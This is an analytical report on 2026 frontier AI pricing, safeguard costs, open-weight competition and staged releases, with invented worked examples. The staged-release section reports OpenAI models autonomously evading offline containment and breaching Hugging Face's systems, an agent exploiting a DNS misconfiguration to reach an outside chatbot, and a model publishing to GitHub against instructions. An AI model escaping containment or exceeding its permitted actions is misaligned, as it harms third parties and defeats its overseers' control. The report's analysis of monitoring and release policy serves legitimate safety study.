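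Competition accounts for much of the price difference between new and slightly older models. A seller can charge a premium only for a model its rivals can't match, and they can usually match it after a few months. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) links the pressure on prices in July to cheap Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI then cut the price of Luna by 80% and that of Terra, its mid-range model, by 20%. It kept the price of Sol, its best model, unchanged for another three weeks.

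OpenAI attributed the price cuts to efficiency and said Sol had rewritten some of the software that runs the models. That work lowered the cost of serving by 20%, and separate experiments made token generation over 15% more efficient, for a combined saving of about 30%. Either OpenAI made other large savings that it gave no figures for, or it accepted a thinner margin on Luna.

The premium is also worth more for some tasks than for others. OpenAI reported that Luna outperformed Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks, at nearly 99% lower estimated cost. OpenAI was comparing its own model with a competitor's, but customers whose work resembles that test have little reason to pay for the most expensive model.

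### One job at 2026 list prices

Much of the cost of running an agent comes from rereading text, so the advertised price can be a poor guide to the total bill. On Fable 5, a job with 5 million cached input tokens, 0.5 million new input tokens and 0.1 million output tokens costs $15, or $5 for each part, ignoring the fee for storing text in the cache. Fable 5.1 has the same advertised price but charges $0.25 instead of $1 per million cached tokens, which lowers the cached part to $1.25 and the whole job to $11.25.

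The table applies the same calculation to other models. The prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, OpenAI's price lists, the summary of the July and August cuts in *Sol now costs over 20% less*, and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. Anthropic's only statement about Mythos Preview's price at the June launch was that Fable 5 cost less than half as much.

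| Model | Cached input, per million | New input, per million | Output, per million | The job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Not given | Over $20 | Over $100 | Over $20 before cache reads |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | $1.00 | $10 | $50 | $15.00 |
| Fable 5.1 | $0.25 | $10 | $50 | $11.25 |
| Fable 5.2 | $0.20 | $8 | $40 | $9.00 |
| Opus 4.1 | $1.50 | $15 | $75 | $22.50 |
| Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 | $0.50 | $5 | $25 | $7.50 |
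| Opus 5.5 | $0.20 | $4 | $20 | $5.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, at launch | $0.50 | $5 | $30 | $8.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, promotion from August | $0.40 | $4 | $20 | $6.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, after the cut | $0.20 | $2 | $12 | $3.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, before the cut | $0.10 | $1 | $6 | $1.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | $0.02 | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1.00 | $10 | $50 | $15.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.40 | $8 | $40 | $10.00 |
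| Gemini 4 Carbon, from December | $0.20 | $4 | $20 | $5.00 |

Between June and November the job became 40% cheaper on Anthropic's best public model, although the advertised price fell by only 20%. But a newer model may use a different number of tokens. CloudZero, a company that sells cost-tracking software, reports independent tests in which Fable 5.2 at maximum effort cost roughly twice as much per task as Fable 5.1. If the same were true of this job, it would cost about $22 rather than $9.

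The companies' prices are also very similar. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $8 and $40. Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Carbon and Sol on promotion all cost $4 and $20. Three companies with different models and chips are unlikely to have identical costs, so they are probably setting their prices by looking at each other's. That makes a list price weak evidence of what a model costs to run.

### Rationing without raising the price

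When demand exceeds capacity, a developer can raise the price until enough customers leave, or keep the price and limit how much each customer can use. Anthropic did the second with Fable 5. It planned to drop the model from subscriptions after two weeks, and until then each use counted double against a subscriber's allowance, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The same monthly fee therefore bought half as much use of the model. Customers who pay by the token also have rate limits, which rise with their usage tier.

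OpenAI's July price cuts reached subscribers in a similar way. Their fees and quotas didn't change, but Terra and Luna used fewer credits, so the same subscription bought more work.

A developer can also make people wait. OpenAI first opened GPT-6 Astra to companies in its trusted access programme and told everyone else to expect it in the coming days, according to the forum thread *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*. Some customers can choose how long to wait. OpenAI's price list for GPT-6.2 Astra includes a half-price rate, a 40% discount for background requests that can take up to eight hours, and a fastest service at three times the standard rate. The same model therefore costs from $4 to $24 per million input tokens, and the fastest service rises to six times the standard rate in March 2027. Running less urgent requests at quiet times lets the developer serve more people with the same chips.

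These limits can ease quickly because supply is growing too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. By November, Anthropic was offering Fable 5.2 to subscribers on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

### How much do safeguards add to the price?

No developer publishes this, but the figures above allow a rough estimate of the computing cost. Anthropic's classifiers have added about 1% to 24% to the cost of running a model, depending on their design. If serving takes 60 cents of each dollar of revenue, as it did across Anthropic in 2025, the classifiers account for 0.6 to 11.5 of those cents. On the $15 job, that is 9 cents to about $1.70. Even this wide range is uncertain, because Fable's margin may be quite different from the company's average and its classifiers cover more subjects than the ones Anthropic measured.

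Outside testing looks cheap relative to a developer's revenue. Anthropic's bug bounty for Fable 5 ran to over 1,000 hours. At a hypothetical rate of $500 an hour, that would be $500,000, or about 0.01% of the company's 2025 revenue. There are no public figures for the salaries of safeguards staff, for vetting applicants and reviewing alerts, or for the customers who left because of false positives. The income lost when a developer delays a release may be larger than all of these.

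Safeguards are probably not a large part of the price, because versions with fewer of them aren't cheaper. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost the same. Google lists the more permissive cyber version of Gemini 4 Carbon at the ordinary price, though it left that version out of a half-price promotion that ran until 30 November. OpenAI charges $20 and $100 for GPT-6 Cyber, which is open only to vetted defenders. That is twice the price of GPT-6 Astra, while GPT-6 Rosalind, OpenAI's model for vetted life scientists, costs the same as Astra. GPT-6 Cyber might cost more because it is a different model, because vetting costs money, or because security firms are willing to pay more.

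Safeguards probably account for a small part of the price of a frontier model, perhaps a tenth at most of what customers pay for computing-heavy work. Research spending, scarce chips and a lack of competitors account for much more.

### Is restriction marketing, or cover for scarce capacity?

Some critics doubt that safety is the real reason for holding models back. After the US government limited releases by both Anthropic and OpenAI, the blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* called the limits "a coup for the AI industry", arguing that a government's belief that nobody should have a product is the best advertisement for it. The criticism has some merit, since the restrictions kept Mythos in the news for months and weaker models could do some of what Anthropic blocked in Fable 5. Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos also found no detectable rise between June and September in the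 share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident.

The poll can't settle the matter, because we would also expect an unchanged rate if the safeguards worked. And it surveyed individuals, who may never learn of an attack on a company that holds their data.

There is better evidence that the danger was real. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which doesn't sell models, found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. Kundu (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, reports that the government asked for a limited preview and wanted to approve customers case by case. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a short-term step and said he was working towards a broader release. The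 companies may well have gained publicity from the restrictions, but that doesn't show that publicity was the reason for them.

The charge about capacity is more plausible, partly because Anthropic gave scarce computing as its reason for planning to take Fable 5 out of subscriptions. It never gave that reason for restricting Mythos 5, and it would not have made much sense there. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model, so selling one to everyone while withholding the other saves hardly any computing. Fallbacks to Opus 4.8 save a little, because it presumably uses less computing. If it uses half as much, and the safeguards divert 5% of the traffic, Anthropic saves about 2.5%. A usage cap would save far more and inconvenience fewer biologists.

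Later events also help to separate the two explanations. If scarce chips were the reason for the blocks on cybersecurity and biology, the blocks should have ended when the chips arrived. Subscribers could use Fable again by November, but narrower blocks remained.

This reasoning doesn't work for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had no public version of that model in April, so it could have been both short of chips and worried about hackers. Either could explain the high price and small group of customers, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

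### Open-weight models are cheap and can't be recalled

Users can avoid the prices, caps and vetting by choosing an open-weight model. Any company with the hardware can sell access to one without having to earn back the training cost, so competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running it. The developer still has to pay for training. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* reports that MiniMax and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, spend two to three times their revenue and don't expect to make a profit in the foreseeable future. Investors are subsidising the low price and could stop doing so.

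An open-weight model can have two kinds of safeguard, and its users can remove both. Classifiers are separate programs, so someone running the model themselves can leave them out. The model's refusal of harmful requests is stored in the weights, and a user can remove it by training the model on a small set of examples, which cost under $200 for one large model. The developer can't see what people ask, close an account or fix a weakness in copies that people already have. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, the government's June order would have had no effect on those copies.

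### How far behind they are

Epoch AI and AISI have both measured how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. *Open-weight models* lists Epoch's findings.

| Published | Measured by | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
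| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's February model on short, narrow tasks, but only as well as Anthropic's November model on long simulated attacks. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity when it came out, but found it significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

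Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag, since developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models* compared 17 benchmarks and estimated a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. If a lag of 6 to 7 months applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match its cyber abilities before the end of 2026.

Open-weight models can already do some of what closed developers block. In October Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. Fable 5.1 would pass the same request to a weaker model.

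### What this means for restricting closed models

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do without it. Suppose the best open-weight model can help with 40 out of 100 attack tasks and the best closed model with 60 (invented figures). Restricting the closed model denies attackers help with 20 tasks. Seven months later, the open-weight model can help with 60 and the closed one with 80. The restriction still covers 20 tasks, but different ones. It delays attackers' access to each ability by about seven months but never prevents it permanently.

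A developer that accepts this reasoning should block only the tasks that open-weight models can't yet do. Anthropic's decision in September to let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities fits that pattern. But allowing the other tasks still adds some risk, because the difficulty of running an open-weight model stops some would-be attackers.

The argument can also justify too much, because developers who compare each new open-weight release with what is already available can call every step small. Ten releases that each add two tasks add 20 in total, even if nobody decided to allow an increase of that size. Regulators could avoid this by comparing each release with what was available on a fixed date, or by setting an absolute limit.

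### The case for open models and the case against

Ben Brooks argues for open models in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He notes that OpenAI and Meta, two quite different companies, were both settling on closed models at the frontier and open models behind it, citing uncertain risks. He thinks this will lead to "digital feudalism", in which everybody rents an essential technology from a few firms. Open weights let auditors look for hidden faults, specialists adapt a model to their own field, and hospitals or small firms use it without sending their data to the developer.

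Brooks concedes that users can undo an open model's refusals, sometimes easily, and that its developer may be unable to withdraw it. But others can also prevent harm. Banks can block payments, security firms can fix flaws, and laboratories that make DNA to order can check what they are making. He would therefore allow open models by default and restrict one only on strong evidence of an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce.

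His argument relied partly on the state of the technology in August 2025, when he wrote that the best models offered bad actors "only negligible advantages". AISI's results from April 2026 and the Firefox attacks make that claim much harder to defend for cybersecurity. But his argument about dependence looks stronger since the US government cut off Fable 5 for customers around the world.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* sets out the opposing views. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which used an open-weight model to investigate its own breach, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replies that defenders move too slowly for this to work, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Pilz and colleagues take a middle position. They expect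 the companies with the most computing power to keep their lead, which would let them offer defenders better tools than attackers have, but they warn that some technologies favour the attacker anyway. For example, a model that is very good at predicting proteins may still not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped to design.

The strongest objection to Brooks's default is that it asks for evidence of harm before restricting a kind of release that nobody can undo. A developer can release a hosted model, watch what happens and pull back, but with open weights, the confident evidence he wants may arrive only after thousands of people have a copy. Brooks's partial answer is to require outside testing before release, with the results shared with government institutes and a written explanation of the decision. That would be more useful for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because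 developers can't withdraw open weights after release. According to The Next Web, though, the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models and reportedly doesn't cover open ones so far.

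## What does releasing a model in stages gain, and what does the delay cost?

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can widen access one group at a time and pull back if something goes wrong. OpenAI tried an early form of staged release with GPT-2 in 2019, starting with the smallest version. The company feared that people would use the text generator to mass-produce false news, but reported no strong evidence of misuse when it published the full version. Because OpenAI published the weights at each stage, it could delay the next release but could not undo an earlier one. Developers of hosted models now stage access mainly by who may use the model.

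### Six stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company reviews the model and its safeguards before the model moves from one stage to the next. Treating access for outside evaluators as its own stage and splitting external deployment by audience gives six stages.

| Stage | Who is exposed | What the developer can learn | What it can still undo |
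|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed research | Mainly the developer's own systems | What the model can do, and whether it tries to get out | Nearly everything, since it can retrain or delete the model |
| Use inside the company | Staff, code and data, and anyone the model reaches online | How the model behaves in long, real work | Access, but not what the model has sent or published |
| Outside evaluators | The company's secrets | Faults that staff overlooked | Access, but not what the evaluators now know |
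| Vetted partners | The partners' systems and customers | How the model copes with unfamiliar systems | Access for a short list of known users |
| Paying customers | Customers and anyone they might harm | Varied everyday use and some deliberate abuse | Access, at the price of breaking customers' work |
| Everyone | The public | The oddest uses and the most persistent attacks | Access, but not answers already given |

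日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes four defences that OpenAI combines, whose relative importance changes from stage to stage. The defences are alignment (training the model to behave as its developers intend), containment, classifiers that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. During research OpenAI relies on containment and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, inside three nested barriers, and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

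Even so, the first stage has not kept harm inside the company. In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models acted autonomously to get around the controls meant to keep them offline, then broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a pre-release review would never have examined it.

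In September, an agent in training exploited a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The company then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. The 35-second figure covers only the time taken to carry out an order to stop, whereas most of the time in September was spent deciding to give that order.

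When staff start using a model for their own work, it gains access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, which OpenAI regards as a large change in risk. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave staff limited access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model did things that earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor for whole sequences of actions, and then let staff back in. In one case the model had published its results on the code-sharing site GitHub, although its instructions were to post them only to Slack. OpenAI soon withdrew the submission, but other people had already seen the idea and used it in their own submissions.

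Employees are also unusual users. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December, concedes that internal use reflects the work of researchers, so the findings may not hold elsewhere. Some failures are too rare to appear without long observation, and when a classifier blocks an action, the company can't see what the model would have done next.

Outside evaluators can look for faults a company has missed, if the company lets them see enough. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* reports that OpenAI worked for several months with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries before releasing GPT-4o in 2024. In November 2026 OpenAI went further and brought in "embedded assessors" from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may see unreleased models, source code, training data and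 monitoring systems, depending on the task.

Critics think this is still too little. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the internal Slack. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Such limits would reduce what this stage can teach, because employees often know which tests were rushed and which warnings nobody followed up.

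The company still decides when to move to the next stage. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a "Critical" one needs them during development too. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra was the first model the company rated Critical, because it could find and exploit security flaws without a person guiding each step. The decision to delay a release therefore rests with managers who would lose revenue from it, though they would also have to answer for an accident.

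After general release, OpenAI also investigates past use of the model. AI agents and human reviewers look for hacking, biological misuse, distillation and misbehaviour by the model itself, and can connect evidence across accounts. This can catch a patient attacker whom a classifier misses, but only after the model has answered some of the attacker's requests.

### The gains and the best first users

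A staged release lets a developer find faults while few people are exposed to them. It can also give defenders time to repair their systems, and it can keep demand within the developer's computing capacity. A stage designed for one of these purposes may serve the others badly, because each calls for a different group of first users.

A developer needs first users who resemble the eventual public in order to find faults. Security engineers at a bank will test a model hard in their own field, but they are unlikely to ask it about a rash, a tenancy dispute or a child's homework. The day after Fable 5 launched, the question "What is protein?" set off a fallback, and a group of vetted cyberdefenders would probably never have asked it. A month with few reported problems among defenders is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave in public.

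Giving defenders a head start can reduce harm even if the model has no faults, because a model that works well may find security flaws that attackers could use. For example, if a model can find 1,000 flaws in common software and defenders can repair 100 a week (invented figures), a four-week head start removes 400 of them, but only for people who install the repairs. The gain depends on there being something to repair, and no software update makes people immune to a new toxin. Leicht expects defenders to deal with cybersecurity risks fairly quickly and to need more weeks for dangers from biology or from autonomous agents.

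Computing capacity affects how much society gives up for the other gains of a staged release. When a developer's chips are fully used, opening the model to everyone would change whose requests are served, but not how many. The loss from holding back the public is then the difference in value between what the excluded users would have done with the model and what the admitted users do with it. If the admitted users do more valuable work, there may be no loss. If half the chips are idle, the loss is much larger.

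A firm that gets a model a month late also starts learning to work with it a month late, while rivals on the approved list are already adapting their products. Leicht, who thinks some restriction is inevitable, agrees with its critics that people learn to work with AI by using it, and that restricting start-ups is bad for innovation.

### When is a stage worth the delay?

A rough test compares the loss that a stage is expected to prevent with the benefit that people forgo while it lasts. A stage pays when

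p × d × L > (1 − b) × B × k

Here p is the chance that the model has a serious fault, d is the chance of finding it during the stage, and L is the loss avoided by finding it then instead of after full release. B is the weekly benefit of full release, b is the share of that benefit people still get during the stage, and k is the number of weeks the stage lasts.

In an example with invented figures, a model's full release would be worth $100 million a week, and a four-week stage keeps a fifth of that benefit because some customers already have access. The delay costs 0.8 × $100 million × 4, or $320 million. If there is a 5% chance of a serious fault and the stage would find it half the time, the chance of a useful discovery is 2.5%. To justify the delay, the loss avoided by finding the fault must exceed $320 million divided by 0.025, or $12.8 billion. If the stage would find the fault only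 10% of the time, the chance of a useful discovery falls to 0.5% and the loss avoided must exceed $64 billion.

So a poorly designed stage is worthwhile only if it could avoid a far larger loss than a good stage of the same length would need to. A developer can also reduce the cost by giving more people access. If the stage kept 60% of the benefit, the cost would halve to $160 million, and with the original 50% chance of detection, the loss avoided would need to exceed only $6.4 billion.

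The length of the stage should be checked separately, because a developer usually learns more in the first week than in the fourth. Suppose that each week costs $80 million, and that the chance of having found the fault rises to 30% after one week, 42% after two, 48% after three and 50% after four.

| Week (invented figures) | Added chance of finding the fault | Loss avoided must exceed |
|---|---|---|
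| First | 30 percentage points | $5.3 billion |
| Second | 12 percentage points | $13.3 billion |
| Third | 6 percentage points | $26.7 billion |
| Fourth | 2 percentage points | $80 billion |

If the loss avoided is $20 billion, the four-week stage yields an expected net gain of $180 million, but stopping after two weeks would yield $260 million. A developer that asks only whether the whole stage is worthwhile can therefore wait too long.

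The test counts only faults that a stage finds, so the value of a head start must be added separately. In this example, if four weeks of repairs reduced the expected damage from attacks by more than $320 million, the stage would be worthwhile even if it found nothing. The test also assumes that the developer responds to a fault by fixing it, or at least by calling off the release. OpenAI's decision to pause staff use of its long-running model counts as a success because the company changed the model and its monitoring before restoring access.

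L, the damage a stage prevents, is easy to overstate. A serious fault in a hosted model will often become apparent soon after full release, and the developer can then withdraw the model. The stage therefore prevents only the damage that would have occurred between release and withdrawal, minus any damage during the stage itself. The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it, so L can include years of harm. The same probabilities can therefore justify a long stage for open weights and a short one for hosted access.

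B is hard to measure too. Someone who finishes a project four weeks late loses something, but usually less than the project is worth. If a rival already sells an equally good model, customers lose little from the delay because they can switch to it, but the stage prevents less harm because attackers can switch too. The formula also gives a dollar of convenience to a customer the same weight as a dollar of harm to a stranger who never used the model. Someone who rejects that equivalence could multiply harm to third parties by two or three.

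Nobody knows p or L precisely for a new frontier model. The calculation is still useful in arguing about a four-week stage, because supporters have to explain why a loss of $12.8 billion is plausible and opponents have to say which number is too high.

The formula also leaves out delays and extra computing before release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its upcoming models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI also estimated that its expanded monitoring added 20% to the computing for the activity it monitored. Customers kept their existing access, but they probably got the next model later.

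### Does learning come from time or from use?

Economists have modelled the same choice for whole economies, and their answers depend on how society learns about harm. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman consider a technology that raises productivity but might turn out to be dangerous. If a disaster happens, some sectors cannot switch back to the old technology. The longer people go without a disaster, the more confident they become that the technology is safe. The best policy in their model is to adopt it slowly at first and then faster, starting where it could do the least damage.

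In their model, if the possible damage is proportional to the productivity gain, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Adopting early adds only to today's output, while a disaster would do damage for years, and that damage would grow faster if the technology improved faster. Firms that don't pay for the harm they cause will adopt too quickly. A uniform tax on the technology helps, but generally can't make each sector adopt at the right time.

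Joshua Gans reaches a different conclusion in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). If regulators learn about harms mainly by watching people use AI, slow adoption slows learning. Faster adoption can then be better, because regulators discover problems sooner and can respond to them. The argument is stronger when society can reverse the decision to adopt.

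In the test above, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that d rises with the number of weeks, while Gans assumes that it rises with the number of users. OpenAI's experience fits both. Its fixed tests missed failures that appeared once people used the model for real work, which supports Gans. But a small, monitored group of employees was enough to find them, which supports starting small. Common failures appear among a few hundred users, while rare ones may appear only among millions. This suggests releasing a model briefly to a small group and then widening access quickly, with close monitoring throughout, rather than keeping it with the same few partners for a long time.

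Both models describe adoption over years and leave out the race between developers, and they weren't designed to decide whether a beta test should last two weeks or four. Their disagreement about reversibility does apply directly to staged release, though. Gans's case for speed is strongest for a hosted model that the developer can switch off. Acemoglu and Lensman's worry that adoption can't be reversed fits open weights, or a hosted model that hospitals and banks can no longer do without.

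### Dean Ball's argument about the payback period

The weekly benefit in the test is the benefit to society as a whole. In the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Dean Ball argues that a later release hurts the developer's finances, because each week of delay shortens the few months in which a model earns back much of its training cost.

Suppose a rival will catch up 26 weeks after the planned release date, and that until then the model would earn $200 million a week above the cost of serving it, or $5.2 billion in total (invented figures). A four-week delay would cut this by $800 million, or about 15%. If early customers still brought in a fifth of the usual earnings during the delay, the loss would be $640 million. The developer couldn't recover the money later, because the delay doesn't change when the rival catches up.

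The premise that frontier models lose their value within months, leaving very little time to make a profit, is widely shared, even by people who want very different policies. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) accepts it and concludes that the companies may fail, and that the government should then run them as public laboratories. OpenAI's price cuts in July, made while cheap Chinese models were putting pressure on prices, are also consistent with it.

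*Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (Page, 2026) reported on 19 June that Ball, who had advised the White House, had taken a job at OpenAI that week. Willison quoted the passage a week later. Ball's interest in the matter is a reason to check the argument, and most of it holds up.

Ball's argument that a review shortens a model's profitable period is strongest when the review delays some developers and not others. If every developer faces the same four-week review, rival models also arrive four weeks later, so the profitable period starts later but lasts just as long. The voluntary American framework comes close to an uneven review, since it reportedly doesn't cover open models, which put much of the pressure on prices.

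A developer's lost profit also isn't an extra loss to society, because B already includes what customers would have paid. But Ball adds an effect on future models, because investors who expect shorter payback periods will put less money into the next one. People who want better models soon will count that as a further drawback of delay, while those who think AI is advancing too fast to control may count it as a benefit, and the formula doesn't determine who is right.

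### How drug approval handles the same problem

For decades, drug regulators have decided how much evidence to require while patients wait for new drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies to test a new drug on increasingly large groups of people. The group sizes and durations below are the FDA's typical figures.

| Step | People | Usual length | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
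| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Safety and dose |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to two years | Signs of benefit, and side effects |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | One to four years | Benefit and adverse reactions |
| Phase 4 | Several thousand | After approval | Longer-term safety and benefit |

A staged AI release resembles a series of drug trials in that exposure grows as evidence accumulates, with a decision before each step. But a drug company usually takes years to reach 3,000 patients, while an AI developer can go from a few thousand employees to millions of customers in weeks. The developer's last step is therefore much larger than its earlier ones.

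Delaying a release can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad, a 1962 American law required companies to prove that new drugs worked, and fewer new drugs reached the market. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell showed that British patients were getting many drugs years before Americans, a gap that became known as the drug lag. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had more than halved the flow of new drugs and that patients had lost more from it than they gained. His critics answered that some of the missing drugs would not have worked. Officials also have more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one, because the victims of a bad drug can be identified and can sue, while few people ever learn that an earlier approval would have saved them. AI developers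 usually face the opposite pressure, because their managers see the lost sales every week.

The FDA also allows expanded access, which lets seriously ill patients take an unapproved drug outside a trial when they have no comparable alternative. In an emergency, the agency can authorise it by telephone. AI developers' trusted access programmes choose users by trustworthiness rather than need. An equivalent of the emergency call might have helped Hugging Face when commercial models refused to analyse its breach. But the developer would have to check quickly that the caller really was the victim, because an impostor with an unrestricted model endangers others, whereas a patient who takes an experimental drug mainly endangers himself.

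Regulators keep some approved drugs under tight control. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy, but only through registered doctors and pharmacies, and required pregnancy tests for women who could conceive. This is close to selling a model with particular uses blocked or reserved for vetted people. A regulator can allow a dangerous product for a narrow purpose instead of choosing only between unrestricted approval and a ban.

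Trials still miss some harms. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, when a further trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025) examines an added complication with AI medical devices. Some give different outputs for the same input, and others change as new data arrive, so a device that passed review may behave differently a year later. Coleman and Pencina think review before sale is still necessary but no longer enough. The FDA can order a manufacturer to collect data on a device already in use, but it considers that power limited and lacks the staff to use it much more widely.

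One proposal for monitoring medical devices is to repeat the original tests at intervals that lengthen as a device proves stable, and to use hospital records to watch devices whose outputs vary by design. Frontier developers could easily do the first part by rerunning the same tests after every update. They also see the traffic on their own servers, which gives them far better information than the FDA gets from scattered hospital reports. But the company that holds the data also has a reason to play down what it finds.

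### Would an FDA for AI work?

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments combined with a government licence that depends on the results. They conclude that simply copying the FDA's system would suit frontier AI badly, for four main reasons.

A drug is a particular molecule at a particular dose. A regulated AI product is harder to define because it could be the weights, the model with its classifiers, or the finished app, and each can change within weeks. The possible harms are also harder to list in advance than the side effects of a pill, so a regulator may not know what to measure. Harm can spread to people who never used the product. Several companies may also share responsibility, with one training the model, another hosting it and a third building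 it into a product.

The Hugging Face breach shows another difficulty with requiring approval before sale, because the model involved was never going to be sold. An untested model can get into another company's systems, whereas an untested drug normally stays in the laboratory. A regulator that wanted to prevent such accidents would have to supervise training and internal use, as nuclear inspectors supervise a plant. Ball prefers supervising companies much as regulators supervise banks, because AI products change too often to be approved one at a time.

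*Leviathan Waking* (Ball, 2026) nonetheless makes a comparison with the drug industry that favours some kind of formal process. Ball imagines a country with a large pharmaceutical industry and no FDA. A company restricts a powerful cancer drug because a slightly higher dose is lethal, then sells it without going through a voluntary government review. When a few patients end up in hospital, the government bans the drug indefinitely. Ball sees the order against Fable 5 in the same way, since it turned a very permissive system into an extremely strict one within weeks, though he admits that much about the dispute was unclear. If he is right, one drawback of having no established procedure is that a government may improvise one in a crisis, with no agreed standard for what counts as safe enough and no date for a decision.

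*Certified Safe* (2024), a report that cites Carpenter and Ezell, still argues that approval regulation deserves serious consideration. It treats some of its recommendations as urgent and says governments should seriously pursue others before applying such a system to frontier models. Carpenter and Ezell think better evaluation methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could help overcome some of the obstacles. The two positions are fairly close, since both make licensing depend on tests and institutions that are still developing. The FDA also built up its requirements over decades. In 1938 Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe, but it didn't require them to show that the drugs were effective until 1962.

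## What happened in the staged releases of 2026?

Between April and the end of autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave some of their strongest models to a small group first, sold others to everyone at once, and withheld one. The US government changed their plans twice in June. The releases are close enough in time, and the models similar enough, to compare which of access, price and safety was compromised in each case, although most of the figures come from the companies.

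### Mythos Preview, April

*Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Fortune learned of Claude Mythos Preview through a data leak in March, and that Anthropic officially announced the model in April. Anthropic released it only to the partners in Project Glasswing because it thought no existing safeguards were strong enough for a public release.

The staged release sacrificed access almost completely. Even after Anthropic added about 150 organisations by the next release, the partners were a tiny share of those who would have paid to use the model. The partners didn't get a low price either, since the models that followed in June cost less than half as much per token.

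Restricting access was supposed to make software safer. Anthropic said in June that the models had helped Glasswing's partners secure critically important programs, but it did not say in that statement how many flaws they had found or fixed. The most useful figure would be the number of repairs that users have installed. Without it, outsiders can see the drawbacks of the restriction but cannot verify much of the benefit.

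### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June

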